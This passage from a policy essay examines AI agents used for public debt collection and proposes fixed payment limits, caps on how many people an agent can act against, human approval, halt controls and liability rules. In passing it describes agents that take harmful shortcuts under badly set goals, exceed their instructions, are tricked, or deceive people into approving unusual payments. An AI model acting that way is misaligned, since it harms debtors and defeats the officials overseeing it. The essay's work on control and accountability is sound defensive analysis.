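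An AI agent with direct access to people's accounts would not need employers, banks or collectors to carry out its orders. Automaticity therefore matters in a different way from the one Marino and Juels describe. Bypassing these parties removes some safeguards, though not strong ones, because the law generally requires employers and banks to comply.

Their discussion of badly chosen goals applies most directly to public agencies. An AI given an imperfectly specified objective may find a harmful shortcut to it. If an agency tells an AI agent to maximise recoveries, the shortcut is to pursue people who don't answer letters, and Robodebt's managers reached much the same result without AI.

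Marino and Juels offer scenarios rather than measurements, and they concede that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, exchanges can identify some users, and some contracts include emergency exits. A public agency would probably choose a system with those controls, so Marino and Juels's worst cases concern criminals and agents outside anyone's control more than benefits offices.

### Limits that the agent cannot change

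If agents sometimes exceed their instructions, limits also need to be built into the payment system. In the Singapore demonstration described earlier, See and Tan let agents propose and negotiate payments, while a smart contract with fixed rules controls whether money can move. A tricked agent could still propose a bad payment, but it could not make one that broke those rules.

A public agency could divide the work the same way, with the agent gathering evidence and drafting a proposal and a person deciding whether to collect. That person would need the time and authority that Robodebt's staff lacked, because an agent that writes persuasively could make a weak case look strong. Marino and Juels suggest that payment platforms require human approval for unusual transactions, but they also warn that agents could deceive people into approving them without proper review.

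A limit on money alone would miss the main risk, so the system should also cap the number of people the agent can act against. Hodge points out that agent payments can be too small to trigger value limits and too numerous for controls designed for a human pace. A daily cap of £50,000 would let an agent take £79, the average monthly instalment in HMRC's plan, from 632 people a day.

The holding period suggested earlier for automatic payments would also let an official undo a mistake that every copy of the agent made.

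The agent needs to be able to answer that the evidence is insufficient, and the agency must not count that answer as a failure. The agent's estimate of how likely a debt is to be real may be unreliable, so requiring specific documents is safer than requiring a minimum level of confidence. For example, where the law depends on fortnightly income, the system could reject any proposed debt that isn't supported by payslips or bank records.

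The Los Angeles researchers had to choose such a default too. They counted an unclear requirement as unsatisfied, because the assistant should flag any case that needs a closer look. But when students ran out of time, the study's website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. A real court that did the same would rule for the creditor because it had run out of time.

An official must be able to halt every copy of the agent, cancel its queued orders and withdraw its access to accounts, without relying on the agent to comply. A private contractor in the United States may have a reason to avoid building this control. Klungness and colleagues explain that a company able to pause or redirect customers' payments is more likely to need a money transmission licence than one that only carries out instructions. Regulators could remove that incentive by exempting controls that can only stop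 a payment or return it to its owner.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Most legal discussion concerns a person whose own AI agent buys the wrong thing. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* explains that under the American law of agency, which long predates AI, someone who appoints an agent is bound by what it does within its actual, implied or apparent authority. US rules also protect consumers against electronic transfers that another person starts without authority. According to Klungness and colleagues, those protections have not been extended to cryptocurrency payments. The law is also unsettled on whether giving an AI access to a bank account counts as authorising everything it does.

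If someone lets an AI assistant answer their post and it admits to a debt they don't owe, a benefits agency might argue that they are bound by its reply. The agency could avoid this dispute by looking for evidence of the debt rather than treating the admission as proof.

Responsibility should be easier to assign when the AI agent works for the agency. Australian social security law already treats a computer's decisions as those of the department's secretary, so the department would have little basis for blaming the software. A supplier might owe the department money under its contract, but a person whose wages the department took should not have to wait for them to settle that dispute.

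Australian lawmakers are considering broader rules. The government, led by the Attorney-General, moved in 2026 to regulate automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep a person accountable. It would also generally bar them from automating discretionary judgements, which the Targeted Compliance Framework did.

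Michigan did not pay quickly even though it was clearly responsible, so a liability rule for AI agents would need to set a deadline for payment as well as establish who is liable. The rule could require the agency to refund the money within, say, 30 days of learning that an agent took it without evidence, with interest from the day of the deduction.
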